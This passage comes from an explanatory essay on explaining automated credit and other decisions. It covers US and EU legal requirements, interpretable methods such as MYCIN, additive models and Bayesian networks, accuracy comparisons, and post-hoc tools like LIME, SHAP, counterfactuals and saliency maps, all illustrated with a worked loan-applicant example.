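Compared with applicants who just passed, Ana is 6 points worse on debt and 2 points worse on missed payments, so debt is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 6 points worse on missed payments and 4 points worse on income, and her letter would not mention debt because she owes less than average. Both letters would be true and both methods are acceptable, but Ana would probably respond to them differently.

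A lender must give the actual reasons for its decision. It may not leave out a principal reason or cite a factor that its system didn't score. If the age of an applicant's car lowered her score, for example, the lender must say so even if the connection with repaying a loan isn't clear to her. The commentary does not require the lender to explain that connection or defend its choice of factors.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, applied these rules to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it wrote that a lender cannot use the complexity or opacity of its algorithm as an excuse for failing to identify the reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the closest reason on the Bureau's sample form if that reason is inaccurate. The Bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. This removed its official reading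 of the law, but lenders must still give specific reasons because the Act and Regulation B require them.

Colorado passed a broader law on AI decisions in 2024, covering areas such as employment, housing and health care as well as lending. The original version entitled people who received an adverse decision to learn the principal reasons for it, how and how much the AI system contributed, and what kinds of data it used. After delays, the law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

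### Whether the law also requires justification

Górski thinks technical explanations satisfy European law only formally. In his view, consumers tend to get either too little information, such as a statement that the lender used AI, or too much, such as formulas and weights they can't connect with their own situation. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction" and argues that the right to an explanation must include a legal justification. The lender would set out the facts of the case and the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and explain how they justify its decision.

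He compares the lender to a judge who consults an expert witness. A Polish court doesn't have to accept the expert's opinion, and if it does, it can't justify its judgment merely by citing that opinion. A bank that buys a score from an outside agency should likewise have to explain why the score supports a refusal.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* already addresses part of Górski's complaint, since a company can no longer comply by sending people a complex formula. His evidence that technical explanations confuse people comes partly from studies with lawyers, who didn't know how to interpret passages that a program had highlighted as important. Their confusion is a good reason to present explanations differently, but it does not show that people need a justification instead.

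His reading of the Consumer Credit Directive is also open to doubt. He stresses that lenders must explain the "significance" and "effects" of automated processing as well as its logic. But a lender could do that by telling Ana that her score decided the outcome, without defending the score. Official guidelines on the GDPR support him better. As he reports, they call for organisations to explain why they consider certain categories of data pertinent and why a profile is relevant to the decision. Answering these questions requires normative reasons, at least for the rule. The Court of Justice cited the same guidelines, but only to say that people should learn the rationale or the criteria behind a decision. It did not require the company to show that the criteria were good.

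A justification can also leave out what an explanation would reveal. Górski mentions COMPAS, an American program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. A court accepted the program's secrecy in a case where the decision had a separate rationale. Even if that rationale was sound, the defendant couldn't tell from it how much the score had counted. Górski's example of a useful technical explanation is that a loan applicant would have been approved if he were 50 or younger. A lawyer could use this to argue that the lender discriminated by age, but the lender's legal justification would probably not mention his age.

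Górski wants the justification in addition to the technical explanation. He suggests that a language model might write the justification from the facts of the case and the output of explanation tools, with a layer of expert rules to guard against invented claims. Unlike the argument-writing model in Justifiable AI, this model would at least start from evidence about what influenced the decision.

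European and American law require lenders to act on acceptable grounds, but mostly through rules other than those on explanations. Discrimination law forbids certain grounds outright. Article 18(3) of the Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to base their assessment on information about the consumer's finances that is relevant, accurate, necessary and proportionate. An explanation helps someone find out whether a lender has broken these rules. If Ana's letter mentioned her friends on social media, she could object that they are not part of her finances. She could not make that objection to a missed payment, and neither Article 18(8) nor Regulation B expressly requires the lender to show that one missed payment justifies lowering her score by ten points.

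## Methods whose reasoning can be followed

A lender that uses Ana's original formula can comply with most of these laws fairly easily. Several other methods are interpretable, but they differ in what they can explain, and at some point each requires people to supply the reasons themselves.

### Asking MYCIN "why" and "how"

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that helped doctors identify the bacteria behind an infection and choose antibiotics. It used rules the researchers had collected from medical experts. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is round and "gram-negative" (a result of a standard laboratory staining test), there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is Neisseria. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions are definitely true.

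MYCIN worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it looked for rules that drew conclusions about identity, then checked their conditions by applying other rules or asking the doctor. The doctor could ask a question in return. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital.

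If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN displays the rule it is trying to apply, Rule 037. It has already established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to live with or without oxygen. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, these facts strongly suggest a family of bacteria called Enterobacteriaceae. If the doctor types WHY again, MYCIN displays the rule one level up, Rule 003, which uses the family to identify the organism. She can also go down a level by typing HOW, which shows how MYCIN established a fact. It cites Rule 027 for the organism's ability to live with or without oxygen, and for the fact that the organism is gram-negative it displays "You said so" and the number of the question.

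MYCIN could do this because it kept a record of each consultation, called the history tree. The tree contained every goal, the rules MYCIN had tried for it, and why any rule had failed. A doctor who had expected Neisseria could therefore find out why Rule 009 had not applied. These answers explain the result by tracing it back to facts about the patient, and they explain the process by showing each step in between.

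MYCIN's explanations are also faithful, because the program translated the same rule that it had just applied. It could do this because the researchers built all the rules from about 60 components and wrote an English template for each component. When programmers write explanations in advance, someone can change the program and forget to change the text. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) gives this as one reason for generating explanations from the program itself.

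### What the rules left out

MYCIN's designers hoped that its rules could also teach medical students. William Clancey built a tutoring program to do this and was surprised by how little the explanations helped. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) illustrates the problem with a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under 8. The drug binds to growing bones and teeth and can permanently blacken the teeth, but the rule doesn't include this information. MYCIN could show a student that it had rejected tetracycline because the patient was 6, but not why the patient's age mattered.

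MYCIN also could not explain its strategy. It tried rules in numerical order, and their numbers depended on when someone had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the reason might be that the alcoholism rule had been entered first.

The certainty factors were also hard to interpret. Clancey found that they generally combined the probability of a cause with a judgement of how important it was to consider that cause when choosing treatment. A dangerous infection could therefore get a higher number than its probability justified, and a doctor reading the rule could not tell how much of the number reflected probability and how much reflected importance.

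Asking the experts who supplied the rules doesn't always reveal why the rules are correct. Clancey reports that doctors very often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or came up with a reason slowly and tentatively. Medical students had long remembered one rule about meningitis by thinking of bacteria "eating" glucose. Biologists had since discredited that explanation, but the rule was still useful.

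Swartout tried to preserve the reasons behind the advice of a program that helped doctors choose doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly excessive amounts. When medical students and junior doctors tried the program in 1979, one asked why it recommended temporarily reducing a dose. Swartout himself had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug. The program could describe its steps but had no record of the medical knowledge behind them. Swartout compares it to someone who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

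His solution, XPLAIN, was a program that wrote the dosing program and kept a record of how it had done so. It started with two bodies of knowledge. One contained medical facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis each make a dangerous heart rhythm more likely. The other contained general principles for treatment, such as giving less of a drug if the patient has a condition that increases the same danger as the drug. XPLAIN matched the principle to the facts and wrote an instruction to check the patient's potassium and reduce the dose if the level was low. When a doctor asked why the program needed the potassium level, it could describe the danger as well as the step it was carrying out.

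Swartout (1983) adds that most of these principles would work for any drug, so only the facts would need replacing. But someone still had to choose the principles, and XPLAIN could not explain that choice. The program's sample answer also explains why the dose should be lower, but not by how much. The older program multiplied the dose by 0.75 if calcium was high, and a doctor might reasonably ask why it didn't use 0.9.

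A recorded reason can also be wrong. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) calls such explanations "post-hoc design rationales", which help people understand why someone wrote a rule and improve it later but don't prove that it is right. He and his colleagues had once thought of them as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. He labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but later thought it would have been more accurate to call the rules representations of what three particular doctors knew.

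### Arguments and past cases

MYCIN's rules are close to formal logic, in which a program derives a conclusion from stated facts and rules. The derivation is the explanation, and it is as good as the premises. Ordinary logic is awkward for law and lending, where most rules have exceptions, because a new fact never cancels a conclusion that already follows.

Argumentation systems allow one argument to defeat another. Suppose a lender's program starts with the argument that it should refuse Ana because she missed a payment. Ana replies that the missed payment shouldn't count because the bank's website was down on the day it was due. The lender answers that the website was working again before the deadline. A common procedure accepts every argument that nothing attacks, rejects whatever those arguments attack, and repeats this with the rest. Nothing attacks the lender's point about the deadline,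 so the program accepts it, rejects Ana's excuse and upholds the refusal. If Ana shows that the website failed again an hour later, the program rejects the lender's point, accepts her excuse and approves her application.

Ana can learn from an explanation of this kind what she would have to show to win. In *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) consider this kind of explanation the best basis for explainable AI in law, because legal conclusions are open to challenge and depend on values. They describe a method that turns a precedent into three rules: one favouring the plaintiff, one favouring the defendant, and one that determines which of them prevails. A losing plaintiff can see that the defendant's rule took priority. But the parties are often arguing about whether it should, and the program only has the answer that someone gave it. It also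 can't check whether the website was really down.

Lawyers also argue from similar past cases, and some AI systems do something comparable. They search for the past cases most like the new one and give it the same outcome. Here are two invented borrowers whom the lender might compare with Ana, who has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment:

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Outcome | Difference from Ana | Difference if a missed payment counts as 10 |
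| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carla | 31 | 12 | 0 | Repaid | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 10 = 11 |
| Dev | 24 | 12 | 1 | Defaulted | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 | 6 + 0 + 0 = 6 |

If the system simply adds up the differences, Ana is most like Carla and gets the loan. If a missed payment counts as much as 10,000 of income, she is most like Dev and is refused. "We refused you because Dev defaulted" is a faithful explanation of that result, and Ana could understand it without any mathematics. But the measure of similarity decided her case, and she would not see it in Dev's file.

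Prajescu and Confalonieri point out that people shown examples have to work out the underlying rule themselves, whereas a rule gives the dividing line directly. Examples can still help. A "semi-factual" explanation, for instance, describes a change that would not have altered the decision. The original formula would have refused Ana even with an income of 32 (64 − 36 − 10 = 18), and knowing this could keep her from aiming for too small a rise.

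### Trees, points and curves

A decision tree is a branching series of questions. Ana's lender might ask whether an applicant has missed a payment and, if so, whether her debt is above 10. Ana answers yes to both, so the lender refuses her. Her path through the tree explains the refusal, and the whole tree explains how the lender decides.

As a decision tree grows, the whole tree becomes unreadable long before a single path does. A tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can have 1,024 endings, but each applicant answers only ten questions. Ana could check her own path in a minute, while someone checking whether the tree treated parents fairly might have to compare hundreds of paths.

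A rule list has a similar problem, because each rule applies only to people whom the earlier rules missed. In *Towards Responsible and Trustworthy Educational Data Mining*, Hooshyar, Kikas and colleagues (2025) used tests that Estonian pupils had taken in third grade to predict their maths results in seventh grade. A program learned 11 rules and a default from the data. The last rule predicted that pupils who enjoy learning and are good at memorising words would do *badly* at maths. This was true of all 13 pupils it covered in the training data, but it covered only pupils whom the other ten rules had missed. The default predicted that everyone left would do well, and the full explanation for those pupils was that no other rule had applied. It covered 110 of the 349 training pupils and was wrong about 51 of them.

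Point scores avoid this because every feature counts in the same way for everyone. Ana's formula is a point score, and doctors use similar ones that they can add up by hand. The drawback is that each extra thousand of debt has to subtract the same number of points, whether the applicant's debt rises from 1,000 to 2,000 or from 50,000 to 51,000.

Additive models remove that restriction by replacing each weight with a curve:

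score = constant + f(income) + g(debt) + h(missed payments)

The curve g could be almost flat up to a debt of 10 and then fall steeply. Microsoft Research developed the best-known version, the Explainable Boosting Machine, which can also include terms for pairs of features, such as debt and income. A prediction is still a sum, however irregular the curves are, so the lender can tell Ana exactly how much each term contributed. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) describes this as providing exact explanations of individual predictions and a view of the whole model.

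People who can read a model can also edit it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, trained an Explainable Boosting Machine to identify people who had had a heart attack from their answers to an American health survey. At the chosen cut-off, it identified 89.0% of the men who had had a heart attack but only 75.4% of the women. The researchers could see that the model combined sex with age, general health and smoking. The gap between the sexes averaged 12.8 percentage points over five runs. Deleting every term that involved sex reduced it only to 4.3 points, because other features carried some of the same information. Editing those terms and also adjusting the constant for each sex reduced it to about 1 point.

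But using different cut-offs for men and women worked just as well, and that can also be done with an opaque model. Both repairs also widened the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct, from 3.8 to 7.0 points. The researchers could see from the curves where the disparity came from, but not which kind of equality to prefer.

The curves also don't show why training gave them that shape. If the lender had learned its weight of −10 for a missed payment from past loans, it could tell Ana only that −10, together with the other weights, fitted those loans best. Her explanation would describe the calculation completely, but it would end at a number that nobody chose. A doctor using MYCIN could at least ask the person who wrote a rule why they wrote it, although Clancey's experience suggests the doctor might not have learned much.

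### A missed payment as evidence

A Bayesian network treats a missed payment as evidence about how likely someone is to default. It consists of facts connected by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each fact given the facts that point to it. The simplest network for Ana has one arrow, from default to missed payments. Suppose that 10% of borrowers default, and that 60% of defaulters and 20% of other borrowers have missed a payment before. Among 1,000 borrowers, that gives:

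| | Missed a payment | Did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Repay | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

Ana has missed a payment, so she belongs with the 240, of whom 60 default. Her risk is 60 ÷ 240, or 25%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without counting people:

(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.06 ÷ 0.24 = 0.25

The result is easy to explain. The missed payment raised Ana's risk from 10% to 25%, and without a missed payment her risk would have been 40 ÷ 760, or about 5%. The calculation applies the same rule every time, so anyone can check it. It also shows that most people in Ana's position repay, which a score of 14 does not show. The network does not include what the lender stands to lose or how much risk it ought to accept, and both are needed to decide whether a 25% risk is too high for a loan.

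The arrows matter as much as the numbers. Suppose Ana has missed two payments. If the missed payments are independent pieces of evidence, 36 of the 60 defaulters and 36 of the 180 others will have missed the second one as well, so her risk rises to 50%. But if a single week in hospital always causes people to miss both, the second adds nothing and her risk is still 25%. Someone has to choose the arrows or let a program infer them from data. Hooshyar and colleagues let a program find the arrows but ruled out some in advance, such as any that would make a pupil's gender depend on test results.

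Larger networks are also hard to read. If ten yes-or-no facts point to the same fact, that fact's table needs 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of the ten.

### Formulas that evolve

Evolutionary search can produce a readable model by a process that gives no reason for it. A program generates many random formulas, tests them on data, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering or combining them. After enough rounds it might arrive at 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments. Anyone could use that formula to explain Ana's refusal as well as if a person had written it.

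The search itself explains much less. A complete record would show that the −10 appeared through a random change in round 412 and that formulas containing it scored higher than competing formulas. This explains how the number got there, but the only reason it gives for using the number is the better score. Another run with different random changes might have produced a different formula that worked equally well.

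*Evolutionary Computation and Explainable AI* (Zhou, Bacardit and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to keep evolved formulas short, such as rewarding brevity along with accuracy, since the formulas tend to grow during the search. People also use evolutionary search for scheduling and logistics, where the output is a plan instead of a formula. A nurse assigned to work on Christmas Day can read the rota, but she can learn from the search only that it found no better rota overall, not why she in particular has to work.

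### Whether readability costs accuracy

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputed the common assumption that a lender must give up some accuracy to get a model it can read. Hooshyar and colleagues summarise her position as a rule that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well. Few would object to that rule, but people disagree about how often an interpretable model does perform equally well. Recent comparisons help to answer this for tabular data, which has a row for each person and a column for each fact.

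They mostly measure accuracy by AUC. In the heart attack study, this is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has had a heart attack than to one who hasn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Bin Tareaf and colleagues compared ten models on 442,067 people. The Explainable Boosting Machine reached 0.8430 and the best opaque model 0.8440, so the opaque model would correctly order about 10 more of every 10,000 pairs made up of one person from each group. Even logistic regression, which is little more than Ana's formula, reached 0.8405.

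Earlier studies with this kind of survey had reported about 0.89. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got the same figure by including an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, which usually follow from heart disease instead of predicting it. Without these two inputs, every model lost about 0.05. The choice of inputs therefore made about fifty times as much difference as the choice between the best opaque model and the additive one.

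*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) also supports Rudin, though less strongly than its headline figures suggest. Across 40 datasets, the Explainable Boosting Machine had the highest average AUC, 0.9188, ahead of two opaque models, LightGBM (0.9174) and XGBoost (0.9168). But 16 of the datasets were synthetic, and it did especially well on those. The averages imply that it was about 0.001 behind LightGBM on the 24 real datasets, which is still close to a tie.

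Other studies show a clearer loss of performance with interpretable models. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive one, and accepts that this is a real loss. In *XNNTab* (2025), a neural network designed to have readable components beat standard interpretable models on nearly all of the datasets tried, which suggests that those models had failed to capture something in the data.

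Choosing an interpretable model can also take some work. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For predicting a quantity, Explainable Boosting Machines and methods that search for a formula usually did best. For sorting cases into two groups, as a lender does, no method was consistently ahead, and the researchers couldn't reliably predict which would do best from the characteristics of the data. A lender that finds one decision tree inaccurate has therefore learned little about whether a good interpretable model exists.

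It is also unclear how interpretable the most accurate of these models are. The additive model for heart attacks used 37 features, plus terms for pairs of them. A doctor could check any one curve, but she probably couldn't keep them all in mind or step through the whole calculation, as Lipton's test requires. Models designed to be more compact did somewhat worse in the 40-dataset comparison, with averages between 0.9048 and 0.9118. Rudin's claim holds up well for models that people can read one part at a time, but less well for models they could take in as a whole.

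### Pupils, rules and networks

Hooshyar and colleagues' study of Estonian pupils also compared interpretable and opaque methods with a combination of rules and a neural network. They had data on 453 pupils and ran two experiments. In one, they divided the pupils at the average maths result. In the other, they tried to pick out the lowest-scoring quarter, who might need help. These are the results for factual and procedural maths:

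| Method | AUC, divided at the average | AUC, lowest quarter | Share of the lowest quarter found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision tree | 0.53 | 0.73 | 48% |
| Rule list | 0.65 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Random forest | 0.67 | 0.78 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.75 | 32% |
| Bayesian network | 0.70 | 0.75 | 36% |
| Neural network | 0.64 | 0.76 | 32% |
| Rules and network combined | 0.66 | 0.79 | 68% |

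The combined method found far more of the struggling pupils, but the evidence for it is weaker than that column suggests. Its AUC was only 0.01 above the random forest's, so much of its lead may come from where each method's standard cut-off happened to fall. The percentages are also consistent with a test group that had only 25 struggling pupils, of whom the combined method would have found 17 and the decision tree 12. When the researchers divided the pupils at the average, logistic regression and the Bayesian network had higher AUCs.

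The study calls the tree, the rule list and the random forest "symbolic" and groups logistic regression with the neural network. Those labels describe how a method represents knowledge, and they don't match how easily people can follow its reasoning. A forest of 100 trees is opaque, but people can read the logistic regression well enough to see that it relied heavily on the pupils' gender. On these figures, the neural network had no clear advantage over the interpretable methods.

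### Photographs and free text

Rudin's claim is least convincing for images and free text. Income means the same thing in every row of the lender's table, but the same pixel can show different things in different photographs. An additive model could give each of the 120,000 numbers in a 200-by-200-pixel colour photograph its own curve, but if the patient moved her arm slightly, the mole would fall on different pixels and the curves would be useless. Even if such a model worked, an explanation such as "pixel 31,407 was too dark" would not help a doctor.

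Text poses a similar problem. A point score that deducted points for the word "bankrupt" in a loan applicant's letter would penalise someone who wrote that she had never been bankrupt. Adding rules for "never", irony and quotations would soon produce a list too long for anyone to follow.

Zhou and colleagues describe this as a mismatch between problem and model. To reach a given accuracy on a problem, a model needs a certain minimum complexity. If that minimum is more than people can follow, an interpretable model won't reach that accuracy. The lender can then accept lower accuracy, or use an opaque model and try to explain it afterwards. A good result on tabular data is little help in identifying which problems are like this.

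### Combining networks with rules

Neural-symbolic hybrids use a neural network to extract findings from data and explicit rules to turn those findings into a decision. Only the second step can be followed. For example, a network could classify a mole in a photograph as having an irregular edge and three colours, and a point score could turn those findings into a recommendation. A doctor could follow the score and check the findings against the photograph. If she saw a smooth edge, she would know that the network had made a mistake, but not why.

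*Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies that combine neural networks with rules, logic or similar structures. In 79 of them, researchers extracted something readable from a trained network, such as a decision tree that imitates it. In 71, they used existing knowledge to guide training, and in the other 123, they built the network and the rules or other structures into one system. The review finds that researchers evaluated these systems in many different ways and seldom tested the explanations on people, so it is hard to tell whether doctors or pupils would benefit from them.

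The hybrid for Estonian pupils shows that a readable structure can still contain something opaque. Hooshyar and colleagues wrote rules in which maths results depend on motivation, cognition, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking) and what the pupil had learned during the test. They gave the network a unit for each of these, and training determined the weights. A teacher could see how much motivation contributed to a prediction and which answers counted as signs of it.

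The network also had an extra unit that did not come from any of the rules. After training, the researchers named it "thinking level and information processing", based on the inputs that affected it most. In the model that predicted conceptual maths, those inputs included the pupil's gender, which a teacher would not guess from the name.

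## Opaque models and explanations produced afterwards

In the Estonian study, researchers named the extra unit by finding which inputs affected it most and choosing words that seemed to fit. Most explanations of opaque models are produced similarly. Training doesn't label what the model learns, so a person or a second program has to do so afterwards.

### Numbers that don't correspond to reasons

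A model can be opaque even to someone who can look up every number in it. Suppose the lender uses a random forest of 500 decision trees, and 310 of them vote to refuse Ana. The path behind each vote is readable. One tree refused her because her debt was above 11.4, another because her income was below 31 and her debt above 9. But the forest would still have refused her if any one of those trees had voted the other way, so no single path is the reason for the refusal. Boosted trees, such as those built with LightGBM and XGBoost, are even harder to read. Each tree only corrects errors left by the earlier ones, so a path that adds 0.03 to the score means little without the paths through all the other trees.

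In the lender's formula, −10 has a clear meaning because it multiplies only the number of missed payments. A weight in a neural network usually multiplies the output of a unit that already mixes income, debt and missed payments, and the next layer combines those outputs again. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this opacity to ordinary training, which optimises prediction and does not create explanatory variables tied to the output.

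Holmberg (2022) goes further in *Towards Benchmarking Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, arguing that a scientific explanation needs a theory that could turn out to be false, whereas a network contains only patterns drawn from examples. The lender's formula would also fail this demanding standard if its weights came from training, although Ana could still use the formula to find out why the lender refused her.

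Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty. Here a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards. Suppose a lender uses an agent to decide each month whether to phone a borrower who has fallen behind or to wait. The reward is the money repaid. For each situation and action, the agent keeps an estimate of everything the borrower will repay from then on, and it updates the estimate after each action:

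new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward + best estimate for the next situation − old estimate)

Suppose the agent's estimate for phoning is 400. The borrower then pays 50, and the best estimate for the next situation is 380, so the agent adjusts its estimate towards their sum, 430. With a learning rate of 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way, to 403. (The full rule also discounts later rewards.) After many such updates, the agent phones whenever phoning has the higher estimate.

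The lender can see that the agent's estimated value was 403 for phoning and 395 for waiting, but not which outcomes those estimates reflect. The borrower might find the money by spending less or by taking a worse loan elsewhere. Both would raise the estimate equally, but the phone call would be easy to defend only if the borrower spent less. In large problems, a neural network produces these estimates, so the lender also can't trace how they were calculated.

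### Imitating the whole model

One response is to train a readable model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque one. The lender could run 1,000 applicants through its network and fit a short decision tree to the network's answers. Suppose the tree agrees with the network on 950 applicants. If the network refused only 100 people, all 50 disagreements could be among them, and the tree would have approved half of the people whose refusals it was meant to explain. Babic and colleagues' objection to such substitutes applies even when the two models agree.

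Researchers use surrogates for reinforcement learning too. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and counts 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. Half of these use decision trees. Small errors matter more here because each action affects the next situation. If a tree matches the agent on 98% of actions and its errors are independent of one another, it has about a 13% chance of matching the agent on all 100 actions in a run. After the first mismatch, it may also face situations that the agent would have avoided.

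In another 54 papers, the agent learns a readable policy from the start, such as a set of rules or an equation, so nothing has to be imitated. Other methods summarise a policy by showing what the agent does in critical situations, or explain a single action. Reward decomposition, for example, estimates the reward for each goal separately. The lender might learn that the agent expected phoning to bring in 60 more than waiting but to lose 20 more through complaints. That is closer to a reason, because someone can argue about whether complaints should count for more. Saulières also notes that counterfactual explanations are less common here than in other areas of explainable AI.

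### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, imitates the opaque model only around one case. To explain Ana's refusal, it would proceed as follows:

1. Create several thousand imaginary applicants by randomly altering Ana's income, debt and missed payments.
2. Run each of them through the network and record the scores.
3. Give more importance to the applicants who are most like Ana.
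4. Fit a weighted sum to the scores and report its weights as the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, write the goal as finding the simple model that minimises this total:

sum of [closeness to Ana × (network's score − simple model's score)²] + penalty for complexity

Without the penalty, running LIME on the lender's original formula would return the weights 2, −3 and −10. With a network, the weights depend on how widely the imaginary applicants vary. Suppose the network ignores debt up to 10 thousand and deducts 6 points for each thousand above that. Fitting a line to applicants with debts of 11, 12 and 13 thousand gives a weight of −6. With debts of 8, 12 and 16 thousand, the weight is −4.5, because the network ignores the first applicant's debt. Both weights summarise the network correctly, but over different ranges of debt, and Ana would not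 know which range the lender had used.

The imaginary applicants can also be unrealistic. *Position* (2026), a paper on causality in explainable AI, points out that LIME changes each fact independently. LIME therefore ignores how one fact affects another, and might create an applicant with almost no income and an enormous mortgage. The network was never trained to predict well for such people, and its arbitrary answers about them can affect the weights that LIME reports for Ana.

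### SHAP and the choice of an average

SHAP starts from an average score and divides the difference between that and Ana's score among the facts about her. The method comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine knowing nothing about Ana and expecting the average score, then learning her income, debt and missed payments one at a time. Each fact changes the expected score. The size of the change can depend on the order, so SHAP averages over every order:

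contribution of fact i = average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here S is the set of facts that came before i, and v(S) is the model's average output when those facts have Ana's values.

For the lender's formula the order makes no difference. Each contribution is the weight multiplied by the difference between Ana and the average applicant, but there is more than one possible average:

| | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Score |
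| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First average applicant | 40 | 10 | 0 | 50 |
| Ana's contributions | 2 × (30 − 40) = −20 | −3 × (12 − 10) = −6 | −10 × (1 − 0) = −10 | 50 − 36 = 14 |
| Second average applicant | 32 | 6 | 0 | 46 |
| Ana's contributions | 2 × (30 − 32) = −4 | −3 × (12 − 6) = −18 | −10 × (1 − 0) = −10 | 46 − 32 = 14 |

Ana's main problem is her income when she is compared with the first average, and her debt when she is compared with the second. Both calculations correctly add up to 14, and both use the same formula and the same file. The first average might come from all of the lender's customers and the second from applicants in Ana's town. A statement that Ana lost 20 points because of her income is therefore incomplete unless the lender says whom she was compared with. American lenders face a similar choice of comparison group under Regulation B.

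Ana also can't tell from a contribution how much she would gain by changing something. Suppose a network deducts 12 points from applicants who have both a debt above 10 and a missed payment, but nothing for either alone. If the average applicant has neither, the whole deduction goes to whichever fact is added second. SHAP averages over both orders, so each fact gets −6. But Ana, who has both, would get all 12 points back by bringing her debt down to 10.

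Three features form only eight sets, but twenty form more than a million, so the SHAP tool usually estimates Shapley values instead of computing them exactly. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, compared SHAP's estimates with the exact values for models where they could compute both. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order.

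### Searching for a counterfactual

A counterfactual search tries altered versions of Ana's details, looking for the one closest to the original that the network approves. Huang and Grote note that this needs little computing power and no access to the network's internals. Many programs stop at a close version because finding the closest would take too long.

Which change is closest depends on how the program measures distance. Under the original formula, any one of three changes would get Ana a loan: 3 more in income, 2 less in debt, or 1 fewer missed payment. In these units, removing the missed payment is the smallest change and raising her income is the largest. As percentages of her current figures, the changes are 10%, 17% and 100%, so the order is reversed.

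According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), even very similar methods can produce significantly different counterfactuals. The paper recommends combining several methods and letting people choose among the results. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) distinguish five types of counterfactual, some about a single case and others about the whole system. They find that most programs produce only one type.

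This variety lets a lender choose the explanation that suits it. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) finds that outsiders may be unable to distinguish deliberate selection from ordinary variation, even when they know a lot about the procedure. Reproducing the lender's result doesn't rule out deliberate selection, because the lender may have produced other counterfactuals and left them out. An auditor can still check whether a single counterfactual is correct by running the altered application through the network.

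### Heat maps that barely depend on the network

For photographs, feature attributions are usually heat maps, which colour each part of the picture according to how much it contributed to the output. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients add up these measurements along a path from a blank picture to the real one. SmoothGrad averages them over noisy copies of the picture. Guided backpropagation works back through the network from the output, discarding negative values. GradCAM takes its measurements at a late layer, so it highlights broad regions instead of single pixels.

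In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, until nothing it had learned was left. Plain gradients and GradCAM produced clearly different maps as more layers were randomised. Guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout. In one integrated gradients map, a bird was still recognisable after several layers were randomised, even though the signs showing which pixels counted for or against the answer no longer matched the original.

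Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than chance on new pictures, yet some of the methods still produced heat maps that looked sensible. Some heat maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model. A doctor who sees the outline of a mole light up may therefore be looking at a property of the photograph rather than of the network.

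Researchers still use the randomisation test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a newer kind of image model and found that the maps changed a lot, as they should. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it describes their effect correctly.

### When the tools give different answers

The lender's formula can be used to compare several of these methods on a model that nobody needs help to understand:

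| Method | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Largest number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | 2 | −3 | −10 | Missed payments |
| Gradient × input | 60 | −36 | −10 | Income, in Ana's favour |
| SHAP, first average | −20 | −6 | −10 | Income, against her |
| SHAP, second average | −4 | −18 | −10 | Debt |

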